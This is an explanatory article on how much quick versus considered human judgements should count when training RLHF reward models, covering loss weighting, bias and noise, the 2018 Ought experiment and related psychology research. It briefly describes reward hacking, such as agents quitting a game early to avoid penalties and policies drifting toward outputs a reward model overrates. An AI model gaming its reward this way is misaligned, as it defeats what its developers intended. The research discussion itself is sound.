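# How much quick and considered judgements should count when training a reward model

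## How a reward model learns from judgements, and where weights enter

A reward model is a neural network that takes an AI system's output and returns a single score for its quality. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic used it for its early assistants, and Meta used it for Llama 2.

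Reward models are learned from judgements because nobody knows how to write the reward down directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that a designer specifies in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a household robot as a case where it is hard to see what the formula would be. Formulas that look sensible can also have loopholes, and an agent that exploits one to score highly without doing what the designer wanted is reward hacking. The survey mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid penalties. In 2011 two research groups independently proposed inferring the objective from people's preferences instead, and RLHF grew out of that work.

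People can usually tell which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a good one, so the typical judgement is a comparison of the form "output A is better than output B". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes annotators (people whom a developer pays or recruits to judge outputs) rating the strength of a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, and users of a product giving a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. A smallish contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, while users' thumbs ratings cost the developer almost nothing.

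The judgements differ a great deal in quality. A quick judgement takes seconds and involves no research or discussion, while a considered one comes after reasoning, looking things up, or arguing with somebody. Both kinds go into the same sum, so the developer must decide how much each counts or accept the weights that the default settings imply.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference d between A's score and B's:

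P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function. The chance is 50% at d = 0, 73% at d = 1, 88% at d = 2 and 95% at d = 3. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these chances, so a score has meaning only relative to another score.

Developers build the network by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the network scores the chosen output and the rejected one, and the training program computes a loss, a penalty for how badly the scores fit the judgement. Lambert derives the loss for one comparison as −log σ(d), where d is now the chosen output's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen output is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

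The influence of a single comparison on the scores depends on the slope of the loss, which has size 1 − σ(d). The slope is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.12 when the network already scores the preferred response two points higher, and 0.88 when it scores that response two points lower. A comparison that the network has learned therefore has little further influence, while a mistaken one that contradicts the rest of the data continues to have nearly the maximum influence.

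Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 prefer A. The 73 pulls towards A and the 27 pulls towards the other answer balance when the difference in scores, d, is 1, where the model predicts that 73% of people prefer A. More disagreement among judges therefore produces a smaller gap in scores.

The Bradley–Terry model is familiar from ranking players in games, where the same players meet repeatedly, but in reward modelling most outputs are compared with few others. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) say that the model is common and successful for this purpose, but that it remains unclear why it carries over.

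### Training the system towards the score

Once the reward model exists, it stands in for the judges. The AI system under training (the "policy", in the field's vocabulary) writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the goal as

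average score − τ × (distance from the starting system)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and τ is a positive number that sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable near the kind of output that people judged.

Errors in the judgements become more serious at this stage. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well on average and still overrate some rare sort of answer, and training will tend to push the system toward that sort of answer because it scores well. A fault in a small share of the comparisons can therefore affect a large share of the finished system's answers. Liu and colleagues list the familiar symptoms as repetitive or overlong text in an exaggerated style, which the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

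Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with Direct Preference Optimization. Its loss for each comparison has the same logistic form as the reward model's, so developers can weight the comparisons in the same way.

### Four places for a weight

The most obvious place is the loss itself. A loss weight is a number that multiplies one judgement's contribution:

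total loss = w₁ × (loss of judgement 1) + w₂ × (loss of judgement 2) + …

In standard training every w equals 1. InstructGPT was an early exception. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and one ranking of four answers yields 6 comparisons while a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI divided each comparison's loss by the number of comparisons from its prompt. Without that, as Lambert explains, prompts with more answers would have dominated the loss, and the reward model overfitted when the comparisons went in as if they were unrelated. (The arithmetic: a nine-answer prompt would have counted six times as much as a four-answer one, for no better reason than that somebody had ranked a longer list.)

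Loss weights can also carry information that the usual processing discards. If five annotators split 3–2 over a pair of answers, common practice is to record the majority's choice and train on it exactly as if the vote had been 5–0. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) instead multiply each pair's loss by a number that grows with agreement among reliable annotators. This multiplier is one half for an evenly split vote and at most 1 for a unanimous one, so a unanimous pair counts at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

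A weight can also sit inside the logistic function. The rationality coefficient β multiplies the score difference before it becomes a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × d)

At β = 0 the judge picks at random, and at large β the judge almost never errs. Changing β changes the score gap that a set of votes implies, whereas a loss weight determines how much each source counts when sources conflict. In the earlier example of 73 people out of 100, the votes imply a gap of 1 if β is 1. If β is 0.5, they imply a gap of 2, because judges this error-prone would reach only 73% agreement even when the difference is fairly large. Multiplying all 100 losses by a half would have left the gap at 1.

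The coefficient β also acts as a weight. When two answers have similar scores, the statistical information in one comparison is proportional to β², so a judge with β = 0.5 supplies a quarter as much information per comparison as a judge with β = 1. Finding the right β for a given kind of feedback is a separate problem.

(Meta tried another change inside the logistic function for Llama 2. Where annotators had graded the strength of a preference, the team subtracted a margin from d, so that an answer rated 5 had to beat an answer rated 2 by more points before the loss fell. According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing the improvement from it diminish with scaling. Most developers cut preference strength down to a bare "A or B" before training begins.)

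The number of judgements of each kind also acts as a weight, though people seldom think of it as one. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 thumbs from users and 10,000 comparisons by experts, and each thumb or comparison enters the training as one loss term with the same weight. At the start of training, when all the scores are equal, every judgement contributes a loss of 0.69, so the experts supply about 1% of the total. To give them half, the company would have to set their loss weight to 100. The hundred-to-one ratio of users to experts follows from the default weight of 1 and from the fact that thumbs cost little to collect. Nobody in this example decided on that ratio, but it is still a choice the company would have to defend if asked.

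Extra training data may not help a reward model if every label has the same weight. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. They mixed 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labels produced by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With all weights at 1, the mixture did no better than the human comparisons alone. With learned weights, it did better than either the human or the synthetic labels alone.

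Their method for learning the weights needs a small set of judgements that the developer trusts, called the target set. The procedure starts with every weight at 1 and trains the reward model. It then calculates how the loss on the target set would change if each weight were slightly larger, adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and repeats. For one target set, Driss and colleagues used comparisons in mathematics, science and coding made by qualified annotators or by automatic checks of the answer. A reward model trained on 155,577 unweighted Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on held-out pairs of this kind, only slightly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving even odds on every pair. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

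They also tested how best to use a limited supply of good comparisons. Reserving 250 to adjust the weights and putting the rest into ordinary training gave the lowest held-out loss at every budget they tried, lower than using all of them for training. This is decent evidence that weights matter in practice, though most of it comes from small networks of half a billion parameters (the learned weights did carry over to networks of up to seven billion). The weights still depend on which target set someone chooses.

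The last place weights can enter is after the reward models are trained. A developer can train one reward model on users' heart reactions and another on expert ratings, then train the policy on a mixture such as 0.3 × (users' score) + 0.7 × (experts' score). These weights are the easiest to adjust in a product because changing them doesn't require a new reward model. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, an equal average of several reward models, as a protection against reward hacking, because a fault in one model changes the average less than it changes that model's own score.

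The mixing numbers, however, may not match each group's actual influence. Suppose 73% of users and 95% of experts prefer answer A in a pair. If both groups' models take β to be 1, the users' model will score the answers 1 point apart and the experts' model about 3 points apart. A half-and-half mixture therefore gives the experts about three times as much influence on this pair. A developer who wants equal influence has to put both sets of scores on a common scale first, and choosing that scale is another decision about weights.

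### Noise and bias

How much weight judgements should get depends on the kind of error in them. Noise is error that averages out as judgements accumulate, because one person is too generous and the next too harsh. Bias is error in a constant direction, so more judgements of the same kind don't reduce it. Preference data contains both. The biases Lambert lists include favouring longer answers, certain formatting, promising openings, and answers that agree with the person asking.

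In an example with invented numbers, somebody has a budget of 100 to estimate the true quality of one output by averaging numerical ratings. A quick rating costs 1 and has a variance of 4, where variance measures noise as the average squared distance from the mean. A considered rating costs 10 and has a variance of 1.

The variance of an average is the variance of one rating divided by the number of ratings. The budget buys either 100 quick ratings, whose average has a variance of 4/100 = 0.04, or 10 considered ones, whose average has a variance of 1/10 = 0.10. If noise is the only problem, quick ratings are much better, because cost times variance is 4 for a quick rating and 10 for a considered one.

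Now let the quick ratings run 0.3 too high on average. The expected squared error of an average is its variance plus the square of its bias, so the quick ratings come to 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and the considered ones win at 0.10. The break-even bias b is the one at which the two are equal:

b² + 0.04 = 0.10, so b = √0.06 ≈ 0.245

For any budget B, the quick ratings have an error of b² + 4/B and the considered ones have an error of 10/B. The two errors are equal when b = √(6/B), so the break-even value of b shrinks as the budget grows.

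| Budget | Quick, no bias | Quick, bias 0.3 | Considered | Break-even bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.0010 | 0.024 |

At a budget of 10,000, the biased quick ratings are about ninety times worse than the considered ones, and nearly all of their error is bias. The larger a developer's budget, the less bias it can accept in quick judgements, because collecting more of them does not remove the bias, contrary to common intuition.

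The same point holds for training a policy. A proposition in *On Training in Imagination* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with learned rewards, separates the error into variance and bias. Averaging over more samples shrinks the variance, but if the bias depends on what the policy does, that bias keeps pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

Pooling sources also does little to dilute a bias when the biased source supplies most of the annotations. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), a paper on dividing an annotation budget among sources that differ in price and quality, gives the bias of the pooled reward estimate as the average of the sources' biases, weighted by their numbers of annotations. For the company with a million thumbs, if the thumbs have a bias of 0.3 and the experts have none, the pool has a bias of 0.297.

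### What the weights should be when the only problem is noise

For pure noise the question has a textbook answer: weight each judgement by one divided by its variance. In the example a quick rating gets a weight of 1/4 and a considered one gets 1, so one considered rating counts as much as four quick ones. No other fixed weights give a weighted average with less error, provided the errors of different judges are independent. (*Random Sampling in an Age of Automation* (2014), an earlier treatment of an accurate, expensive annotator alongside a cheap, noisy one, makes the same assumption about their errors. It fails when both kinds of judge fall for the same trick.)

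Suppose a budget of 100 is split equally between the two kinds of judgement, giving 50 quick ratings and 5 considered ones. A plain average of all 55 has an error of 0.068, which inverse-variance weighting lowers to 0.057. This rule gives noisy judgements a small weight, but never zero. The rationality coefficient, β, leads to the same conclusion, since a judge with half the β supplies a quarter of the information on close pairs. Standard fitting accounts for this once the formula uses the right β.

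The rule can also be used to check the weight of 100 in the company's case. If an expert comparison has a quarter of a thumb's variance, the right loss weight for it is 4, and the experts' share of the loss rises from 1% to just under 4%. A weight of 100 would make sense only if thumbs had a hundred times the variance of expert comparisons, if thumbs were biased, or if the company had some other reason to want parity.

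Inverse-variance weighting no longer gives the best estimate when the quick ratings are biased. If the quick ratings in the example of 50 quick and 5 considered ratings are 0.3 too high on average, these weights give an error of 0.103, slightly worse than spending the whole budget on considered ratings. If the developer knows the size of the bias and adds its square to the quick average's variance before taking the inverse, the quick average's share of the estimate drops from 71% to 54%. The error falls to 0.092, lower than with all quick ratings (0.13) or all considered ones (0.10). Biased judgements can therefore still be worth having if someone has measured the bias. The straightforward way to measure it is to collect both kinds of judgement on the same outputs, so the developer has to pay for some considered ones anyway.

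### Better measurement, or a stronger claim

All of this arithmetic assumes one true value that people report with more or less error, so a judgement counts for more when it has less error. A judgement can also count for more because the person who made it has a stronger claim to be heard. A pharmacist is the better judge of whether a chatbot got a dose right, so the first reason applies. The second applies to how a chatbot should talk to people who are dying, where one might give those people's ratings extra weight whatever their variance.

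Liu and colleagues treat whose preferences a reward model should represent as a question about what to estimate: the average preference of everybody, the preference of some subgroup, a separate one for each person, or a compromise among them. Data can show that quick ratings drift away from considered ones, but can't settle this question because there is no true value to measure the options against.

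Both reasons end up as the same number w in the training program, so it is easy to act on one while believing you are acting on the other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score, based on whether the annotator's answers stay the same across different times, wordings and orderings. This is a reasonable correction for noise. But if people who work in their second language answer less consistently, the formula will also give them less say in how the system behaves, without anyone having decided that it should.

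## Predicting considered judgements from quick ones: the 2018 Oxford and Ought experiment

A developer with both quick and considered judgements can train a model to predict the considered ones, using the quick ones as clues, instead of averaging the two. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues proposed and tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). The team came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and from Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning to support human deliberation.

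The researchers give the example of a site that recommends video lectures to a student based on clicks and likes, which mostly reflect quick judgements. A lecture can look useful at first glance and still be full of mistakes, so the student would rather have ratings from somebody who had checked the lecturer's sources. Each such rating might take five hours, and nobody will pay for millions of them. Likes cost almost nothing, and on some lectures they agree with the careful rating, because some flaws, such as missing sound, are obvious right away.

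Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe the same idea in terms of reward. An AI system should take whichever action people would approve of most after thinking for a long time, for example five days. Evans expected that training on signals that are easy to collect might work at first, because they correlate with considered approval, but would go wrong later as the two diverged. His research goal was to make training on considered judgements competitive, using a similar amount of data and without taking twenty times as long.

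### Quick answers as evidence

The 2018 team scored each model by

error = average of (considered judgement − prediction)²

over considered judgements that the model had not seen. Quick judgements never enter this average. They are part of the information behind the predictions, and they should influence a prediction only as far as they help to get the considered judgement right.

Evans's slides illustrate this with an imaginary judge called Alice, who estimates the probability that political claims are true. On the claim that Obama will enforce Sharia law, she answers 0% both after 20 seconds and after long research. She moves from 50% to 0% on a claim that Mitt Romney cut the government of Massachusetts, and from 50% to 100% on one about Marco Rubio skipping defence votes. A fixed weight for quick judgements would treat her three quick answers alike. A model that has seen both kinds of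 judgement on enough questions could learn that a quick 0% from Alice is almost as good as a considered answer, while a quick 50% is worth very little. It could also learn to subtract a constant bias.

Developers therefore don't have to fix one weight between quick and considered judgements in advance, though some choices about weights remain. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought about the project, suggests using quick judgements as noisy labels or as a regulariser (an extra term that discourages a model from fitting a few considered judgements too closely). Both methods need a number that sets how much the quick judgements influence the model. The developer can choose it by checking predictions against considered judgements set aside for this purpose, much as Driss and colleagues later did with their target set.

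Making the considered judgement the formula's target is a larger choice, because it then overrides the quick judgement whenever the two differ, however many people gave the quick one. That is easy to defend if considered judgements are more accurate, but if they merely express different values, the developer is favouring those values over those expressed in quick judgements.

### Fermi comparisons and political claims

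The experiment needed questions that people could guess at quickly and answer better with time. In the first task, Fermi comparisons, participants used back-of-the-envelope estimates to judge, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. They could do arithmetic but could not look anything up. In the second task, they judged statements by American politicians and journalists, taken from the fact-checking site Politifact, and could search the web. In both tasks, they answered with a probability that the statement was true.

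On a Fermi question, each person had 15 seconds for a quick answer, then another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The team collected 18,577 Fermi judgements from 619 people and 7,974 Politifact judgements from 594 people. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task.

Most participants were volunteers from social media who were interested in improving their probability judgements. The team had used paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a pilot, but struggled to find a payment scheme that would get workers to make a real effort without looking up the Fermi answers. Anyone who wants considered judgements from a crowd faces the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell from an answer whether someone thought carefully about it.

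Some of these "considered" judgements involved little deliberation. Participants had four minutes to think, or eight with a search engine, which is far less than five days. They could also stop early, so a few "slow" judgements took 30 seconds or less.

Every considered judgement in the data came with a quick one from the same person. To imitate a developer who has few considered judgements, the team hid most of them from the models during training. In the harshest version, the training data included only the quick answer for 90% of question-person pairs, the quick and medium answers for 7%, and all three for 3%. Collecting only those answers would cut the maximum answering time for Fermi to about a tenth. A milder version included the considered answer for 10% of pairs.

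### What the error table implies

The most successful model was a fairly simple Bayesian linear regression. It pooled everyone's answers to a question, ignored who gave them and what the question was about, and extrapolated along the time axis. The second-best model, SVD (singular value decomposition), is a standard technique for predicting film ratings from the ratings of people with similar taste. The team also tried neural networks that learned a representation of each person and question.

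| Mean squared error | Fermi, all kept | Fermi, 10% kept | Fermi, 3% kept | Politifact, all kept | Politifact, 10% kept | Politifact, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
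| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

With all the Fermi data, the regression improves on guessing 50% by 0.138 − 0.098 = 0.040. With only 3% of the considered judgements, it improves by 0.138 − 0.114 = 0.024, which is 60% of the gain with all the data. With SVD, which does slightly better at that level, the figure would be 65%.

For Politifact the gain falls from 0.014 to 0.010, so about 70% of it remains, though the differences are so small that rounding in the third decimal place would allow anything from 60% to 85%. There was also less accuracy to lose on Politifact, because even with all the data the regression's error was only 10% lower than that of guessing 50% every time, compared with 29% lower on Fermi.

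Taking the square root of these errors converts them to percentage points. On Fermi, the typical gap between prediction and considered judgement was 37 points for the constant guess, 34 for the regression with 3% of the considered judgements, and 31 for the regression with all of them, so none of these predictions would be much use for a single question.

The quick answers probably explain the performance that remained when only 3% of the considered judgements were kept for training. A third of the Fermi judgements were considered ones, so that 3% was fewer than 200 judgements across 2,379 questions, and at least eleven questions in twelve had none. The regression ignored the wording of the questions, so it could tell those questions apart only by their quick and medium answers. The team had also removed most of the quick answers that belonged to the held-out considered judgements. The models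 were therefore mainly predicting one person's considered judgement from other people's quick ones, which is close to what a reward model does when it pools annotators.

The last row of the table shows the error of a model that predicts the true answer with certainty. This error is the average squared distance between people's considered judgements and the truth, so it is also the participants' own error. It was 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact, while answering 50% to every question would give 0.25. Even with eight minutes and a search engine, the participants did only slightly better than that.

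The pilot suggests a possible reason. According to Evans's slides, giving people more time (up to 320 seconds for Fermi and 540 for Politifact) raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 79% on Fermi and from 56% to 65% on Politifact. People also became more confident, and confident mistakes add heavily to squared error. Squared error tended to fall on Fermi but rise on Politifact, so by that measure extra time tended to make people worse at judging politicians' claims, even though they picked the right side more often.

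### The team's own verdict

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was "unlikely to be a good testing ground" for predicting considered judgements. One reason was that quick and considered answers were too similar. The considered ones were more accurate, but by less than the team had hoped, so learning the difference could improve a model's predictions only slightly. The team recommended tasks where judgements improve steadily with extra work.

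They also could not separate differences between people from noise. When they ranked participants on half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. This is unsurprising with a median of five questions per person, but it means the data give no support for weighting some people in that group above others. The answers also carried little information, since most people said nearly 100% to easy questions and about 50% to hard ones.

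The third problem was that the models could not use the questions themselves. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models the team tried to train on them overfitted. This is the most damaging of the three problems for reward modelling, because a reward model has to score new outputs that nobody has judged, and a method that works only by pooling other people's answers to the same question cannot do that. The test questions also came at random from the same pool as the training questions, so the 60% figure describes ordinary cases and may not hold for the rare, overrated outputs that a policy drifts towards in training.

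Both tasks had objectively right answers, whereas much of what reward models learn is preference. The team also started a third task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work. This task would have been the closest to reward modelling, but too few volunteers took part for the data to be usable.

### Does deliberation improve judgement?

The case for using considered judgements as the target depends on their being better than quick ones, which psychologists have tested more directly. Many psychologists distinguish intuition, which is quick and automatic, from deliberation, which takes effort and can override intuition. Time is only a rough guide to which of the two produced an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts an objection by the psychologists Keren and Schul that speed, consciousness and effort can vary independently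 in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate. Evans and colleagues accepted this and defined their judgements by time and access to information instead of mental process.

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) did more to suppress deliberation. Most participants read a news headline and had 7 seconds to say whether it accurately described a real event, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then judged the same headline again with no time limit and no dots to remember. The main experiment had 1,012 participants, who each judged 16 political headlines, half of them false. About 400 of the participants were a comparison group who judged each headline only once, with no time limit.

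With time to think, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. In the statistical model, the odds ratio separating true from false headlines grew by about 43%. Bago and colleagues found that people favoured headlines that suited their politics to the same degree in both answers. If people used deliberation to defend their own political side, as one theory predicts, their second answers should have been more partisan.

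This is good evidence that a little thought helps with a factual question, even without any research. The comparison group also showed a problem with asking the same person twice. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had first given a quick answer gave less accurate final answers than people who had answered only once, which suggests that the quick answer hindered them. A separate test found the same effect for politically neutral headlines, but there was no such effect for headlines that suited people's politics.

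In the 2018 experiment, each person answered three times, and no group answered only once. Participants may have stuck to their first answers in the same way, which would make quick and considered answers look more alike than if different people had given them, and make quick answers look like better predictors. A developer who collects both kinds of judgement to measure bias in the quick ones should have separate people give them, or at least check for this effect.

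The best-known evidence in the other direction is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In one study, 49 students judged brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed with experts' ratings less than the others did. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Agreement with expert opinion was also lower there, both among students who analysed their reasons and among those who evaluated every attribute of every course.

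Wilson and Schooler offer two explanations. Looking for reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what makes a jam good. Going through many attributes makes the options look more alike, so people distinguish between them less. If the second explanation is right, having annotators fill in a long checklist before choosing between two answers could blur a difference they would have noticed straight away.

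Agreement with experts may not be the right standard for judging what students like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded in a follow-up that a changed attitude is not necessarily worse and might even be better informed. Their argument that the change can be harmful assumes that people often already form satisfactory preferences on their own.

These findings can be reconciled. People judging a headline can recall facts that count against it, and they recall more when they think for longer. The jam students had no further facts to recall and learned nothing new about the jam by analysing their reasons. On this reading, considered judgements should be the target where deliberation brings in relevant information, as it does for a medical claim or a piece of code. For the tone of a joke, the quick reaction may be the better measurement. This is an inference from a handful of experiments,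 none of which involved chatbot answers.

Quick and considered judgements can differ without either being more accurate. *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares* (2016) reports experiments in the United States and India in which people divided money. Intuition made them care more about how their share compared with the other person's, while deliberation made them care more about the total. Neither preference can be checked against facts, so a developer who trains on considered judgements here would be choosing efficiency over equality, probably without noticing.

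People may also overrate deliberation in general. In the 13 studies in *Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 3,066 participants rated the reasoning of people in short stories and preferred slow thinkers to fast ones. *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this held even when both kinds of thinker had been accurate. Large language models had the same preference. So a developer's sense that careful judgements deserve more weight is poor evidence that they do.

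### How people judge when they know they are training an AI

Annotators who are given more time may not use it to think about consequences. A group at Washington University in St. Louis has studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer.

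*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed how they played when they knew their choices would train an AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share even when it cost them money.

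The follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested whether this was intuition or calculation. In three experiments, the researchers told some participants that they would be training an AI to respond to proposals in a later session, either their own or other people's. Participants who would make the later proposals themselves stood to profit from accepting unfair offers, because they would earn money immediately and teach the AI to accept their own unfair offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues concluded that people rely on intuition when they train AI.

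The conclusion depends on treating rejection as the intuitive choice, which some evidence supports. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* found that more reflective people accept more unfair offers, and it reviews experiments in which people who calmed or reinterpreted their emotions also accepted more. But Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues argue in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* that the intuitive response depends on how unfair the offer is.

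A person may also reject an unfair offer after careful thought because they want the AI to learn fairness. The title of the group's own earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, suggests this kind of deliberate choice. The rejection alone doesn't show whether it came from a quick reaction or a considered principle. The experiments do establish that people's judgements change when they know they are training an AI, so two sets of judgements made at the same speed can still differ because only one group knew what their answers were for.

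### Work since 2018

The project stopped early, and Ought lists its data-collection app, ThinkAgain, as discontinued. The code and both datasets are still public, but Ought's repository has only ten stars on GitHub, which suggests little interest from other researchers.

Ought saw the work as a small test of a larger plan called iterated distillation and amplification. In that plan, people reach better judgements with help (amplification), then a fast model learns to predict those judgements (distillation), and the cycle repeats with the model as part of the help. Predicting considered judgements resembles the first distillation step.

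The technical obstacle has since become smaller. The 2018 team calculated that a model given the true answer to each question and how confidently people usually respond would have had an error of 0.112 on Politifact, against 0.123 for their best real model. They took this as a sign that a strong language model would help, but they had too little data to train one. Developers now start with language models that already encode much of the relevant factual knowledge.

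*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* has a similar aim with this newer starting point. The project fine-tuned a language model on expert ratings of critiques of arguments, so that it could rate critiques in a single forward pass, without writing out any reasoning first. The trained model agreed with the experts' ratings of new critiques considerably better than the untrained one did. It still did better when the critiques were reworded, so it had not merely learned to recognise a style. Most of the improvement came from recognising poor critiques, many of them written by language models, and it is less clear how much the model improved at telling a good critique from a very good one. The project used no quick human judgements, so it does not show how much they would add to a model that starts with this much knowledge.

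## Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

A developer with a fixed budget must decide how many judgements of each quality to buy before deciding how much each one should count. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked which mix of cheap and expensive labels gives the most accurate model for the money. A label is the answer attached to a training example. Their tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, on which guessing is right half the time.

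The high-quality labels were the correct answers that came with the tests. To make weak ones, Mallen and Belrose trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on 8,000 correct answers and recorded its predictions on up to 50,500 further questions. They then trained Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, on these labels. They assumed prices of $1 for a high-quality label and $0.50, $0.10 or $0.01 for a weak one. Only the ratio matters, since the careful labels they had in mind would cost far more than a dollar.

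A small model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake, so its labels are biased as well as noisy. The budget calculation for biased ratings suggests that these labels should be better value than careful ones when money is short and worse value when it is plentiful. The experiment's results matched this prediction.

### Weak labels first, careful labels second

The main method fine-tunes the model on weak labels until it stops improving on held-out examples, then fine-tunes it again on high-quality labels. The held-out labels came out of the same budget. The method doesn't need a loss weight to give the high-quality labels more influence, because the second stage can correct errors from the first and no later stage undoes those corrections. Mallen and Belrose did not try the reverse order or a single mixed stage, so the experiment doesn't show that this order is best.

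They also tried several variants. One added two examples with weak labels to every prompt. Another, uncertainty sampling, used the high-quality labels for the questions where the model was closest to 50–50 after the first stage. A third added a loss term that favours confident answers. The last used examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

The table gives the best accuracy for each budget, with the share of labels that were weak in brackets.

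| Budget | Weak label $0.10, plain | Weak label $0.10, examples in prompt | Weak label $0.50, plain | Weak label $0.50, examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% (all) | 63% (all) | 50% (none) | 51% (10%) |
| $65 | 70% (all) | 75% (all) | 56% (90%) | 59% (90%) |
| $257 | 77% (90%) | 77% (90%) | 63% (90%) | 73% (none) |
| $1,025 | 82% (30%) | 84% (30%) | 80% (none) | 83% (none) |
| $4,097 | 87% (none) | 88% (none) | 87% (none) | 88% (none) |

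When weak labels cost ten cents each, it is best to buy only weak labels with a budget of up to $65 and only careful labels with a budget of $4,097. In between, a mixture is best. At $257, weak labels make up 90% of the labels bought and about half the spending. At $1,025, they make up 30% of the labels and only about 4% of the spending.

How much the mixture improves on careful labels alone depends on the prompt. Buying only careful labels costs the same whatever the price of weak ones, so the results in the fifty-cent columns are an upper limit on what careful labels can achieve alone. For $257, careful labels alone reach at most 63% with plain training, compared with 77% for the mixture. With two examples in the prompt, they reach 73%, and the mixture's lead shrinks to four points, less than the spread between runs. The examples show the model what the task is, and much of the weak labels'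 benefit seems to have come from doing the same.

With a $257 budget, uncertainty sampling reached 79%, against 77% for plain training, but it made no difference at the other budgets. The confidence term didn't help. Putting examples in the prompt without fine-tuning never exceeded 58%. When a better small model supplied the weak labels, they worked well enough alone that there was less reason to mix in careful ones.

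### Why a capable model may need few careful labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the comparison on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with three models of different ability. Even 1,024 high-quality examples did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, while 256 brought out most of it in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels were not worth buying for that model at any budget.

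Their explanation is that a label can teach the model something new, or it can indicate which of the things the model already represents the developer wants it to report. Fine-tuning on a few dozen questions often makes a model answer unrelated questions correctly, and a few dozen questions can't have taught it those answers. Indicating what to report takes very little information. In an idealised case where a model has 1,024 candidate notions of "a good answer" and each correct yes-or-no label rules out half of those remaining, ten labels are enough to leave one.

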